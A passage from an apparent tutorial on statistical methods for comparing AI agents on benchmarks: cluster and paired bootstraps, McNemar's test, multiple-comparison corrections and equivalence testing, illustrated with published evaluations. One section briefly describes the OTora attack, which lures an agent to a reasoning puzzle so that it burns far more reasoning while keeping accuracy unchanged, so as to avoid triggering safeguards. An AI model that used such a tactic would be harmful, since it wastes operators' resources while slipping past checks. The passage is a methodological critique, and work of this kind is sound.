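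### Three ways to resample

The **stratified bootstrap** keeps the set of sites fixed:

1. From site 1's 60 results, draw 60 with replacement. Do the same for each of the other sites.
2. Combine the 300 drawn results and compute the score.
3. Repeat B times and take the percentile interval.

The **cluster bootstrap** redraws the sites but leaves the results within each site alone:

1. Draw five sites with replacement.
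2. Each time a site comes up, include all 60 of its results.
3. Compute the score, repeat B times and take the percentile interval.

For example, if the draw is sites 2, 5, 1, 2 and 4, the resample has 43 + 27 + 47 + 43 + 31 = 191 completed tasks and a score of 63.7%.

The **two-stage bootstrap** redraws both:

1. Draw five sites with replacement.
2. Each time a site comes up, draw 60 of its results with replacement. A site that comes up twice gets two separate draws.
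3. Compute the score, repeat B times and take the percentile interval.

With sites of equal size, short formulas give the standard errors that these simulations approximate. If p_j is the accuracy on site j and p̄ is the average over sites:

SE_stratified = √( Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / m ) / G

SE_cluster = √( Σ (p_j − p̄)² ) / G

SE_two-stage = √( SE_stratified² + SE_cluster² )

For agent A, 1.96 standard errors come to:

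| What the computer draws | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks, ignoring sites | 2.8 | 62% ± 5.5 |
| Tasks within each site (stratified) | 2.7 | 62% ± 5.3 |
| Whole sites (cluster) | 5.5 | 62% ± 10.8 |
| Sites, then tasks within them (two-stage) | 6.1 | 62% ± 12.0 |

The stratified interval is slightly narrower than the one that ignores sites, because every resample has exactly 60 tasks from each site and can't over-represent easy or hard sites by chance. The cluster interval is twice as wide. The correlation between tasks on the same site is only about 0.06, but the design effect multiplies it by 59, the number of other tasks on the site.

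The two-stage bootstrap has two opposing errors, much like those of the pigeonhole bootstrap. It counts twice the random variation from each site's choice of tasks, but it captures only about four-fifths of the variance because it redraws just five sites. For agent A the errors almost cancel, giving a standard error of 6.1 points instead of the correct 6.2. With many sites, hardly any variance is missing, so the double counting makes the interval a little too wide.

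Recent benchmarks use all three methods. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning models. It uses a stratified bootstrap with 20,000 resamples, keeping the number of tasks in each research category fixed. Its intervals show how much the scores depend on the choice of tasks within those categories.

*Omni2Web* (2026), a benchmark for website development, has 918 test instances based on 129 source webpages. Instances from the same page share its layout and visual style, so the researchers use a cluster bootstrap, which draws 129 pages with replacement and includes all of a page's instances each time that page is drawn. The 129 pages provide enough groups for this method. In one part of the benchmark, Gemini 3.5 Flash led Claude Opus 5 by 3.8 points and stayed ahead in 99.99% of the resamples.

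Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the two-stage method in *BountyBench*. They tested whether agents could find, exploit and repair 40 real security flaws in 25 open-source code repositories, which play the same role as websites. An agent had up to three attempts at each task, which they combined into one yes-or-no result. Each of their 10,000 resamples draws 25 repositories, then flaws within each one. They reason that because the agents and task types are fixed, the only randomness is in which repositories and flaws the benchmark includes.

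The second stage has little effect in *BountyBench* because 17 of the 25 repositories contain only one flaw, and resampling a single result always returns that result. It matters most for LibreChat, which has five flaws. A plain cluster bootstrap would have been simpler and would probably have given similar intervals.

### Why five sites are too few

The order of the sites in a cluster resample doesn't affect the score, so five sites allow only 126 distinct resamples:

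(2G − 1)! / ( G! × (G − 1)! ) = 9! / (5! × 4!) = 126

A simulation with B = 10,000 draws the same 126 combinations repeatedly, and a larger B only reduces simulation error. An evaluator could instead list all 126 scores with their probabilities and read off the exact percentile interval, which for agent A is 51.3% to 72.7%. Ten sites would allow 92,378 distinct resamples, and the two sites in WASP would allow three.

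The cluster interval is also too narrow, for two reasons. One is the missing fifth of the variance. The other is that five sites give only a rough idea of how much sites vary, while the factor of 1.96 assumes that the evaluator knows this precisely. A **t interval** corrects both. It treats the five site accuracies as five data points:

p̄ ± 2.776 × s / √5

The standard deviation s, calculated with a divisor of G − 1, is 13.8 points. The factor 2.776 comes from the t distribution for five data points. The resulting interval is 62% ± 17.1 points, or 44.9% to 79.1%, more than three times as wide as the stratified interval. If true site accuracies are normally distributed, the t interval has 95% coverage, while an interval of ± 1.96 cluster-bootstrap standard errors has only about 85%.

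A simpler method gives almost the same range without assuming that site accuracies follow a bell curve. Half of all sites fall above the median, so the chance that five random sites all fall on the same side of it is 2/32, or 6.25%. The range from the worst of the five sites to the best, 45.0% to 78.3%, is therefore a 93.75% confidence interval for the agent's accuracy on the median site.

Economists have long studied this problem because they often have data from only a few states or regions. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, found in simulations that standard clustered tests give too many false alarms when there are between 5 and 30 groups. The false alarm rate could be 10% when it should be 5%. They brought it back to 5% with a cluster version of the bootstrap-t, which resamples whole groups and recalculates the clustered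 standard error in every resample.

*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for researchers who use regression, likewise warns that the actual coverage of clustered intervals may differ greatly from the stated level. It recommends three remedies that also apply to agent benchmarks.

The **cluster jackknife** leaves out one site at a time and measures how much the score changes. If s₍g₎ is the score without site g, then:

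SE = √( (G − 1)/G × Σ (s₍g₎ − s)² )

Agent A's accuracy falls to 57.9% without site 1 and rises to 66.3% without site 5. The jackknife uses the five scores obtained by leaving out one site at a time, and gives a standard error of 6.2 points, the same as in the t interval. The two standard errors can differ when sites have unequal numbers of tasks, and MacKinnon and colleagues cite simulations in which tests based on the jackknife are usually the most reliable.

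The **restricted wild cluster bootstrap** keeps every site in every resample. It calculates how far each result deviates from what would be expected if there were no real effect. Then, for each site, it randomly either keeps the signs of all the deviations or reverses them all. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including this method in most analyses of clustered data.

**Randomization inference** can work in some cases where the wild bootstrap fails. A simple version for comparing two agents is the sign-flip test:

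1. Subtract agent B's accuracy from agent A's on each site, and average the differences.
2. Assume that the agents are equally good, so each site's difference was as likely to favour B as A.
3. List every combination of plus and minus signs, and compute the average for each.
4. The p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

With five sites, there are 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns. Even if A does better on every site, the observed pattern and its mirror image both count, so the two-sided p-value can't go below 2/32 = 0.0625. No result on five sites can therefore be significant at the 5% level with this test, however large A's lead is. The usual form of the wild cluster bootstrap has the same limit because it also has only 32 sign patterns. With six sites, the minimum is 2/64 ≈ 0.031.

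In one experiment in *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026), an agent could complete a task safely only with information from another agent's message. Delivering the message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7%. The experiment has 240 matched comparisons, but they come from only 12 task pairs, each run five times with each of four models. The sign-flip test over the 12 pairs gives p = 0.00049, which Zhu notes is the lowest possible value, 2/4,096. When Zhu left out one pair at a time, the gain of 74.2 points stayed between 72.3 and 76.4. This is good evidence that no single pair was responsible for the gain, but it doesn't show that the 12 pairs are typical of other tasks.

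None of these methods can make up for having too few sites. If agent A's benchmark had 120 tasks on each of the five sites instead of 60, the t interval would typically shrink only from ±17.1 points to about ±16.2. Spreading the original 300 tasks over 20 sites, with 15 on each, would shrink it to about ±8.1. Designers have a reason to prefer many tasks on few sites, since setting up a site usually takes more work than writing another task for an existing one, but this is a poor use of tasks for supporting general claims about websites.

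### A 14.8-point lead that depends on the grouping

*CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calculates intervals both ways on the same results. Its benchmark tests whether agents can repair software when they can both edit its code and operate the running program through its screen. The 36 web tasks belong to nine families, and the 29 game tasks come from 12 source games. Three of the models, including GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol, attempted every task three times.

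In each of 20,000 resamples, Wang and colleagues drew either single tasks or whole task families, and kept these three models' results on each drawn task together. The table shows GPT-6-Astra's lead over GPT-5.6-Sol in average success across the three attempts.

| | Lead (points) | 95% interval, drawing tasks | 95% interval, drawing families or games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 14.8 | 3.7 to 25.9 | −1.3 to 33.3 |
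| Games | 29.9 | 17.2 to 43.7 | 15.3 to 47.2 |

The lead on games is almost as secure when whole games are resampled, but on web tasks the interval includes zero when families are resampled. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-6-Astra's advantage on the web comes mostly from one kind of problem, in which the agent has to interact with a drawing canvas after objects on it have changed shape. With nine families, the bootstrap leaves out any particular family in about 35% of resamples, so a lead that relies on one or two families can easily disappear.

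The researchers created some tasks by changing a single requirement in an existing one, so the two are closely related, which is another reason to favour the family interval. The interval from drawing tasks suits a claim about more tasks from the same nine families. The family interval is the better guide for a claim that GPT-6-Astra is better at repairing web software in general, though with only nine families it is probably still too narrow.

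### Equal weight for sites or for tasks

Agent A's benchmark has 60 tasks on every site, so the average over tasks and the average over sites are both 62%. The two averages usually differ when sites have different numbers of tasks. Suppose site 1 had 180 tasks and the agent still completed 78.3% of them. The average over tasks would rise to 66.7% (280 of 420), while the average over sites would stay at 62%.

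Averaging over tasks describes performance on a typical task in the benchmark, while averaging over sites describes it on a typical site. Both are valid, but the number of tasks on a site often reflects only how easy they were to write. If the evaluator knows how often users visit each site, weighting sites by those visits is better than either average.

Whether a benchmark gives equal weight to groups of tasks or to individual tasks can affect a ranking. *CUA-SWE* gives equal weight to its four domains, which have 36 web, 29 game, 20 server-operations and 20 mobile tasks. On first attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol scores 42.2% and Grok-4.6 scores 41.9%. Both models completed 44 of the 105 tasks, so they would tie if each task had equal weight.

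Equal weight for sites also makes small sites more influential, which can widen the interval. With weights w_j that add up to 1 and n_j tasks on site j, the stratified standard error is:

SE = √( Σ w_j² × p_j(1 − p_j) / n_j )

If site 5 had only 10 tasks, the stratified interval for agent A would extend about 7.7 points each way with sites weighted equally, compared with 5.7 points with tasks weighted equally.

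Weighting and resampling are separate decisions. Wang and colleagues draw whole families but still give every task equal weight, so they divide by the number of tasks in each resample, which varies. The number also varies in *BountyBench*, where drawing LibreChat twice adds ten flaws and drawing a typical repository twice adds two. An evaluator has to choose the weights before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily choose weights that favour a particular agent.

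### Separate intervals for each site

An evaluator could avoid the choice between methods by reporting one interval per site. For agent A, the Wilson intervals are:

| Site | Task accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 66.4% to 86.9% |
| 2 | 71.7% | 59.2% to 81.5% |
| 3 | 63.3% | 50.7% to 74.4% |
| 4 | 51.7% | 39.3% to 63.8% |
| 5 | 45.0% | 33.1% to 57.5% |

Each site's interval extends 10 to 12 points from its centre, about twice as far as the stratified interval for all five sites, because each site has only a fifth of the tasks. The single-site intervals are still useful to someone who cares about one site. A company that uses only site 5 should pay more attention to that site's 45% than to the overall 62%.

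A developer with five intervals can also choose to report only the most flattering one. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 8% of the time on every site. With 60 attempts per site, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of the five sites shows two or fewer successful attacks, a rate of at most 3.3%. A developer who reported only that site would be reporting less than half the true attack success rate. Site-by-site comparisons between agents have a similar problem. If two agents are equally secure on every site, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of finding at least one false difference, unless the evaluator corrects for the number of comparisons. Evaluators can prevent this kind of selection by naming the site of interest before the test, or make it visible by publishing the results for all five sites.

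## What overlap between two intervals shows

Two agents can differ even if their confidence intervals overlap, because each interval describes one agent rather than the difference between them. Many readers compare the intervals by eye and conclude from an overlap that the agents don't differ. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this among the common misreadings of confidence intervals.

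Two systems' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the systems is statistically significant. On the same 300 tasks, agent A completed 62% (interval 56.5% to 67.5%) and agent B completed 56% (interval 50.4% to 61.6%). The intervals overlap by about five points, but a paired test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.008.

### How large a lead each method requires

Let d be A's observed lead, and SE_A and SE_B the standard errors of the two scores. A's interval extends 1.96 × SE_A below its score, and B's extends 1.96 × SE_B above. The intervals separate only if:

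d > 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B)

If the agents had attempted different random tasks, their errors would be independent. The variance of the difference would then be the sum of the two variances, and a test at the 5% level would require:

d > 1.96 × √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

The square root of the summed squares of the two standard errors is always smaller than the sum of the standard errors, just as the long side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides together. Adding the standard errors assumes that A's score is too high exactly when B's is too low. Independent errors often partly cancel in the difference between the scores.

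Agents that attempt the same tasks also share some of their luck, because a sample with many hard tasks lowers both scores. If r is the correlation between their results, a paired test requires:

d > 1.96 × √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

For A and B, r is 0.72, and the three methods require very different leads:

| Method | Smallest lead that counts (points) | In tasks, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
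| Separate 95% intervals must not overlap | 11.1 | 34 |
| Test for independent samples | 7.9 | 24 |
| Paired test | 4.2 | 13 |

A's lead is 6 points, or 18 tasks, so only the paired test detects it. If A's true lead were also 6 points and evaluators repeated the comparison many times, with 300 new tasks each time, the paired test would detect the lead about 80% of the time and the test for independent samples 19% of the time. The intervals would separate less than 1% of the time.

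Schenker and Gentleman (2001), in *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap*, compared the overlap method with the standard test for independent estimates. They found that the overlap method rejects the null hypothesis too rarely when there is no difference, and misses more real differences than the standard test. They advise against using it for formal tests unless the analyst knows its deficiencies and lacks the information for a better method.

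Using a method that rarely finds a difference is cautious when the claim is that A beats B, but lenient when the claim is that A and B are comparable, because each difference the method misses then looks like support for the claim.

Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, calculated how the p-value depends on the overlap between two intervals. For independent samples with equal standard errors, two 95% intervals that just touch give p = 0.006. At p = 0.05, the intervals overlap by 59% of an arm, which is the distance from the score to one end of its interval. Cumming rounds this to a rule of thumb that p is at most about 0.05 when the overlap is about half an arm or less. The rule works if each sample has at least ten results and neither interval is more than twice as wide as the other.

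Judging a difference by interval overlap also requires independent samples, which agent benchmarks rarely have. The intervals for A and B overlap by 92% of an arm, which agrees with the p = 0.13 from the test for independent samples. So even an accurate reading of the overlap misses a difference that the paired test detects.

### Why 83% intervals don't solve the problem

Some statisticians have proposed changing the confidence level of the intervals so that overlap matches a test. If both standard errors equal SE, intervals of ± z × SE just touch when the estimates differ by 2z × SE. The 5% test for independent samples requires a difference of 1.96 × √2 × SE. Setting the two equal gives z = 1.386, the multiplier for an 83.4% interval.

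The level rises only to 85.6% when one standard error is twice the other. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking whether 84% intervals overlap also approximates a 5% test well when the intervals are asymmetric, as they are for low attack success rates. Cumming objects that readers expect error bars to show 95% intervals, so they would misread the shorter 84% bars and think the scores more precise than they are.

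Corotto (2020), in *Making the Error Bar Overlap Myth a Reality*, recommends error bars for charts with several groups, based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. The chart maker calculates how far apart two averages must be to count as different, allowing for the number of comparisons. Each average then gets a bar that extends half that distance on either side, so two bars separate only when their averages differ by more than the full distance.

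Shared tasks upset the 83% rule as well. With equal standard errors, the level at which overlap matches a paired 5% test depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between the agents' results | Standard error of the difference, in multiples of SE | Matching interval level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 1.22 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 0.72 (agents A and B) | 0.75 | 54% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 34% |

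The 83.4% interval for A runs from 58.1% to 65.9% and the one for B from 52.0% to 60.0%, so they still overlap. *Confidence intervals for dependent data* (Afshartous and Preston, 2010) extends the method to correlated results. But the correlation differs from pair to pair, and a chart of ten agents has 45 pairs, so no single set of bars would be right for all of them. Reporting an interval for the difference between two agents is simpler.

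### The difference on each task

Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the differences on individual tasks. Score each task 1 if only A completed it, −1 if only B did, and 0 if the agents had the same result. The average of these scores is the paired difference, and its standard error is:

SE_paired = √( variance of the task differences / n )

Of the 300 tasks comparing A and B, 30 are scored 1, 12 are scored −1 and 258 are scored 0, so A's average lead is 18/300, or 6 points. The variance is 42/300 − 0.06² = 0.136, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.2 points for A's lead. The formula with r gives the same answer. The formula for independent samples gives −1.9 to 13.9, which includes zero.

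Miller calls the reduction in error "free" because it requires no new tasks or runs, and asks researchers to publish pairwise differences with their standard errors and correlations. Readers can't work out those standard errors or correlations from the separate scores. Each row below describes a possible benchmark in which A completes 186 of 300 tasks and B completes 168, so each system's interval is the same in every row.

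| Both complete | Only A | Only B | Neither | 95% interval for A's lead (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 | 18 | 0 | 114 | 3.3 to 8.7 | 0.000008 |
| 156 | 30 | 12 | 102 | 1.8 to 10.2 | 0.008 |
| 104 | 82 | 64 | 50 | −1.9 to 13.9 | 0.16 |
| 54 | 132 | 114 | 0 | −4.2 to 16.2 | 0.28 |

The intervals overlap by the same amount in every row. In the first row, A completes every task B does and 18 more, which is very strong evidence that the agents differ. The second row is the actual example. The third shows what unrelated results would look like, and in the fourth, each agent tends to succeed where the other fails.

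If a report gives only separate scores, the formula for independent samples is a reasonable fallback. Agents usually find the same tasks hard, so r is usually positive and the fallback interval is too wide. If that interval excludes zero, the difference is probably real, but if it includes zero, task-level results are needed to settle the question. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, note that the intervals of four defences all overlap, but all four were run on the same tests, so a paired analysis might still show differences between some of them.

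Pairing removes the variation in task difficulty that both agents share. It doesn't make tasks on the same website independent, and the interval from 1.8 to 10.2 is still calculated as if they were. Miller gives a clustered version of the paired formula, which adds up the differences between the agents' scores on each task within each group.

### The paired bootstrap

The percentile bootstrap also works on these task differences. The method subtracts B's result from A's on each task, then repeatedly resamples the 300 differences and averages each resample. This gives an interval of roughly 2.0 to 10.3 points, very close to the one from Miller's formula. The common mistake is to resample A's and B's results separately and then subtract. A resample for A might then contain many easy tasks while the one for B contains many hard ones, which couldn't happen on a shared benchmark. This would widen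 the interval back to about −1.9 to 13.9 points.

The same resamples also give a p-value, which is twice the share of averages at or below zero or twice the share at or above zero, whichever is smaller. A has no lead in about 0.27% of resamples, so p is about 0.005. Researchers usually add 1 to both the count and the number of resamples so that the p-value can't be exactly zero.

*The Commercial Tax* (2026) uses this method to compare retrieval systems on 1,000 shared questions. Gemini's interval overlaps those of the top two systems by about a point, but paired tests against them give p-values of 0.0003 and 0.001. The paper calls overlap a "badly conservative and formally invalid test of a paired difference".

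For a claim about websites in general, the computer should draw whole sites, with both agents' results on all their tasks.

### McNemar's test

Pass-or-fail results allow an older and simpler method, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant tasks, where one agent succeeds and the other fails, because a task that both complete or both fail favours neither. If the agents were equally good, each discordant task would be as likely to favour A as B.

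A and B have 42 discordant tasks, which split 30 to 12. In the exact version of **McNemar's test**, the p-value is the probability that 42 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly in either direction. The binomial distribution gives p = 0.008, which is 2 × BINOM.DIST(12, 42, 0.5, TRUE) in a spreadsheet.

There is also an approximate version, where b and c are the two discordant counts:

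z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is 18/√42 = 2.78, which gives p = 0.0055. Some software first subtracts 1 from the gap between the counts, a continuity correction that raises p to 0.009. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact version below 25 discordant tasks and the corrected approximation above that. There is little reason to use an approximation, since computers can calculate the exact version instantly.

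McNemar's test depends only on the discordant counts. Adding 1,000 tasks that both agents always complete would leave the p-value at 0.008 but shrink A's lead from 6 points to 1.4. Evaluations should therefore report the interval for the difference alongside the p-value, so readers can judge whether the lead is large enough to matter.

### When the intervals don't overlap

A gap between two intervals is much more conclusive than an overlap. If the normal approximation holds, non-overlapping 95% intervals always imply a significant difference at the 5% level. When the intervals don't overlap, the lead is greater than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B). The paired standard error is at most SE_A + SE_B, which it reaches when the correlation r is −1, so the lead is greater than 1.96 paired standard errors whatever the correlation.

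Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) state the opposite in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. Their 4,861-item benchmark tests whether a model can pick the right dictionary meaning of a word in context. They write that systems with non-overlapping intervals can turn out to be indistinguishable once the analysis accounts for shared difficulty, and that this was the more common case in their results. But shared difficulty makes r positive, which shrinks the error of the difference and makes the systems easier to tell apart.

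Their published leaderboard shows the reverse of what they describe. GPT-5.5 scored 95.6% with an interval from 95.0% to 96.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.9% with an interval from 94.3% to 95.5%. These intervals overlap, yet the paired bootstrap gives GPT-5.5 a lead of 0.68 percentage points with an interval from 0.08 to 1.28 (p = 0.03). Philippov and colleagues treat the two models as indistinguishable because the lead is not statistically significant after correcting for testing three pairs.

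Correcting for multiple comparisons can make a difference non-significant even when the two intervals don't overlap. For independent samples with equal standard errors, 95% intervals that only just separate have p = 0.0056, which becomes 0.056 when multiplied by ten for ten comparisons. A difference can also be non-significant despite separate intervals if each system's interval is computed as if tasks were independent and only the paired test accounts for tasks being grouped by website.

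The third way matters most for attack success rates, because the normal approximation fails when successes are rare. Suppose none of 50 attacks succeeds against one defence, and 4 of the same 50 succeed against another. The percentile bootstrap gives intervals of 0% to 0% and 2% to 16%, which don't overlap. But only four attacks had different outcomes under the two defences. If the defences were equally effective, all four would favour the same defence with probability 0.125, which is McNemar's exact p-value. The gap between the bootstrap intervals is therefore not good evidence that the first defence is better.

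### An attack that is supposed to leave accuracy unchanged

Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, use overlap to support a central claim, that their attack leaves an agent's task accuracy unchanged. The attack leads the agent to a web page with a long reasoning puzzle, so that it finishes its task correctly but uses up to ten times as much reasoning. The attack counts as successful only if accuracy stays the same, because errors could trigger safeguards that stop the agent early.

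Li and colleagues tested three models on three kinds of agent, with 50 tasks in each setting, and computed bootstrap intervals with 1,000 resamples. For GPT-3.5 on online shopping tasks, accuracy was 92% without the attack (interval 82% to 97%) and 94% with it (84% to 98.5%). The intervals with and without the attack overlap in all nine settings, which they interpret as "confirming" that the attack preserves correctness within the precision of the evaluation.

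With 50 tasks, that precision is low. Suppose the shopping agent had completed only 36 tasks under attack instead of 47. Its accuracy would have fallen by 20 points, from 92% to 72%, but the Wilson interval for 36 of 50 reaches 82.5% and would still overlap the interval without the attack. If 10 tasks had changed from success to failure under attack and none from failure to success, McNemar's test would give p = 0.002.

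The observed accuracies are better evidence for the claim than the overlap is. Accuracy didn't fall in any of the nine settings, and in seven it rose slightly, so a drop of 20 points is unlikely. Checking whether the data also rule out a drop of 5 points requires an interval for the paired difference and a decision about how large a drop would matter.

### Comparing many pairs

Ali, Ahmed and Azim (2026), in *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives*, tested how often 19 models could name the right kind of doctor from 546 patients' descriptions of their symptoms. Gemini was right 90.3% of the time (Wilson interval 87.5% to 92.5%) and Grok 88.3% (85.3% to 90.7%).

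More than half of each interval overlaps the other, and a test for independent samples would give p = 0.28. But one model was right and the other wrong on only 23 descriptions, and Gemini was right on 17 of those. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.035, and the paired bootstrap interval for Gemini's lead is 0.4 to 3.9 points, which also excludes zero.

This was one of four pairs that the researchers tested, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. They therefore used **Holm's correction**, which has three steps:

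1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on down to 1.
3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to match.

| Pair | Discordant descriptions | Original p-value | Multiplied by | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM and Bi-LSTM | 51 to 22 | 0.001 | 4 | 0.004 |
| Gemini and Grok | 17 to 6 | 0.035 | 3 | 0.104 |
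| XLM-RoBERTa and Grok | 28 to 39 | 0.222 | 2 | 0.444 |
| SVM and XLM-RoBERTa | 31 to 38 | 0.470 | 1 | 0.470 |

The researchers trained the SVM, Bi-LSTM and XLM-RoBERTa models for this task. Gemini's lead over Grok is no longer significant after Holm's correction. The simpler Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by m, the number of tests. Both corrections limit the chance of any false positives across all the tests to 5%, but Holm's never detects fewer differences.

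Correcting for multiple comparisons gives readers some protection against researchers who test many pairs and report the best one. One objection is that the correction makes the verdict on Gemini and Grok depend on which other pairs the researchers tested. The same 17-to-6 split would have been significant if they had tested only this pair. A single comparison named before the test needs no correction, and for the rest a report can give both the original and the adjusted p-values.

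Without a correction, false alarms become more likely as more pairs of systems are compared. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models, which make six pairs, on 400 shared questions. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of simulations. Bonferroni's correction reduced this to 4%.

He then compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. Tests that ignored the shared questions also found five, so pairing made little difference here. Pairing matters most when the models' results are strongly correlated and their scores are close.

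The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the researcher makes, including those the report leaves out. Chandrahas reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. A ranking implies a comparison of all 36 pairs, so he corrected for all of them, not just the eight neighbouring pairs. Three of those eight did not differ significantly. He had only total scores, so he used unpaired tests. Paired tests might have distinguished more of the pairs.

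The overlap method can appear to work in a large enough comparison. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian medical rules and called two models separated if their Wilson intervals did not overlap. This rule separated 155 of the 378 pairs, and McNemar's test with Holm's correction, run on every pair as a check, separated 154.

The close match probably arises because Holm's correction and non-overlap happened to be about equally strict here. With 378 pairs, of which 154 are significant, Holm's correction requires a lead of about 3.7 paired standard errors for the next pair to count as significant. Non-overlap requires the same lead if the models' standard errors are equal and the correlation between models is about 0.44. With only two models, no correction is needed and a lead of 1.96 paired standard errors is enough, but non-overlap would still require 3.7 under the same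 conditions.

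## When the evidence supports calling two systems comparable

Calling two agents comparable requires evidence that any difference between them is smaller than a stated margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Neither detecting a difference in a paired comparison nor failing to detect one is enough.

### Why failing to detect a difference isn't enough

A statistical test can miss a difference between two agents because they attempted too few tasks. Suppose agents A and B had attempted only 30 tasks, and A alone completed three of them while B alone completed one. A's lead would be about 7 points, close to its lead on the full 300 tasks, but McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.63 instead of 0.008. If a high p-value counted as evidence of comparability, an evaluator could call almost any two agents comparable by running fewer tasks.

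Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, writes that researchers often wrongly conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent. Drug researchers had faced the same problem decades earlier, when they needed to show that two formulations deliver the same amount of a drug to the body. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, describes their usual solution, which was to test for a difference at the 5% level and also require an estimated 80% chance of detecting a difference that mattered.

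The power requirement keeps tiny studies from passing, but very large studies can fail because they detect trivial differences. With 30,000 tasks, a lead of half a point could easily be statistically significant, so two almost identical agents would not count as equivalent.

### The two one-sided tests procedure

No statistical test can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but a test can rule out differences large enough to matter. Unlike a standard test, the **two one-sided tests procedure** (TOST) assumes that the systems differ by at least the margin, then tests whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption in both directions.

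Let d be the observed difference, SE its paired standard error and m the margin. The procedure is:

1. Test whether the true difference is above −m. This passes if (d + m)/SE is at least 1.645.
2. Test whether the true difference is below +m. This passes if (m − d)/SE is at least 1.645.
3. Conclude that the systems are equivalent within the margin only if both tests pass.

The number 1.645 cuts off 5% of the bell curve on one side. Rearranging the two conditions shows that the systems are equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference, d ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −m and +m. With the paired bootstrap, the ends of this interval are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the bootstrapped differences.

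Requiring the 90% interval to fit inside the margin keeps the chance of a false claim of equivalence to at most 5%. The true difference can't be both above +m and below −m, so only one of the two tests can pass wrongly, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Requiring the 95% interval to fit would lower that limit to 2.5%.

Often a difference matters in only one direction. A company that replaces its agent doesn't mind if the new one is more secure than the old one, as long as it isn't much less secure. Showing **non-inferiority** requires only the test on the harmful side, however far the 90% interval extends on the other. It is also the right standard for showing that an attack such as OTora doesn't lower accuracy.

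### Agents A and B

Suppose that before the test, the evaluators had set a margin of 5 points for task accuracy and 3 points for attack success rate. The paired results are:

| Score | Difference (points) | 90% interval | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | A minus B: 6.0 | 2.5 to 9.5 | 5 | Equivalence not shown |
| Attack success rate | B minus A: −2.0 | −4.6 to 0.6 | 3 | B is non-inferior, but equivalence not shown |

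The data show that A is more accurate than B, but not whether its lead is large enough to matter. The interval for the difference in accuracy includes values below the 5-point margin and values well above it.

For attack success, the upper end of 0.6 rules out a success rate against B that is 3 or more points higher than against A. The lower end of −4.6 means B could still be more secure by more than 3 points. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.29 here, so an evaluator using that test alone would have reported "no significant difference" and missed that B is non-inferior.

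A company thinking of replacing A with B therefore has good evidence that the change would meet the security margin, but it might lose up to 9.5 points of accuracy. Replacing B with A would meet the accuracy margin but could raise the attack success rate by up to 4.6 points. Neither replacement meets both margins, even though the agents' separate intervals overlap for both scores. A claim about websites in general would need wider intervals.

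### Who sets the margin, and when

The margin should come from the people who would be harmed by a wrong decision. In medicine, it can come from patients. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of a 100-millimetre pain scale for people with back pain, who report feeling "slightly better" instead of "equal" at a difference of 9 millimetres.

If a company's agent meets 1,000 injections a month, each extra percentage point in the attack success rate means ten more successful attacks a month. A three-point margin would therefore allow up to thirty more, which might be tolerable if the attacker can only change the wording of a summary, but not if the attacker can send money. A developer that wants to call its product comparable has an incentive to choose a wide margin, so customers should judge the margin for themselves.

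The right margin also depends on the starting rate. A rise of 3 points matters little if half of all attacks already succeed, but it would quadruple a rate of 1%. For a strong defence, a margin of 3 points is probably too wide.

Some researchers take the margin from an earlier study. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which tried to replicate a brain-stimulation experiment, set its margin at the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. If the true effect is smaller than that, the original study was too small to detect it reliably. This is a sensible way to check an earlier claim, but the margin doesn't depend on how large an effect must be to matter.

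Evaluators have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always choose one wide enough to fit the data. For example, agents A and B would be "equivalent" in accuracy with a margin of 10 points and in attack success with a margin of 5 points.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied what happens when a research pipeline replaces the language model that scores its proposals with a newer version. One experiment gave both versions the same background facts to see whether their scores would move closer together. The gap shrank by 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Zhang and Yang then calculated the smallest margin that would contain the 90% interval, which was 0.143.

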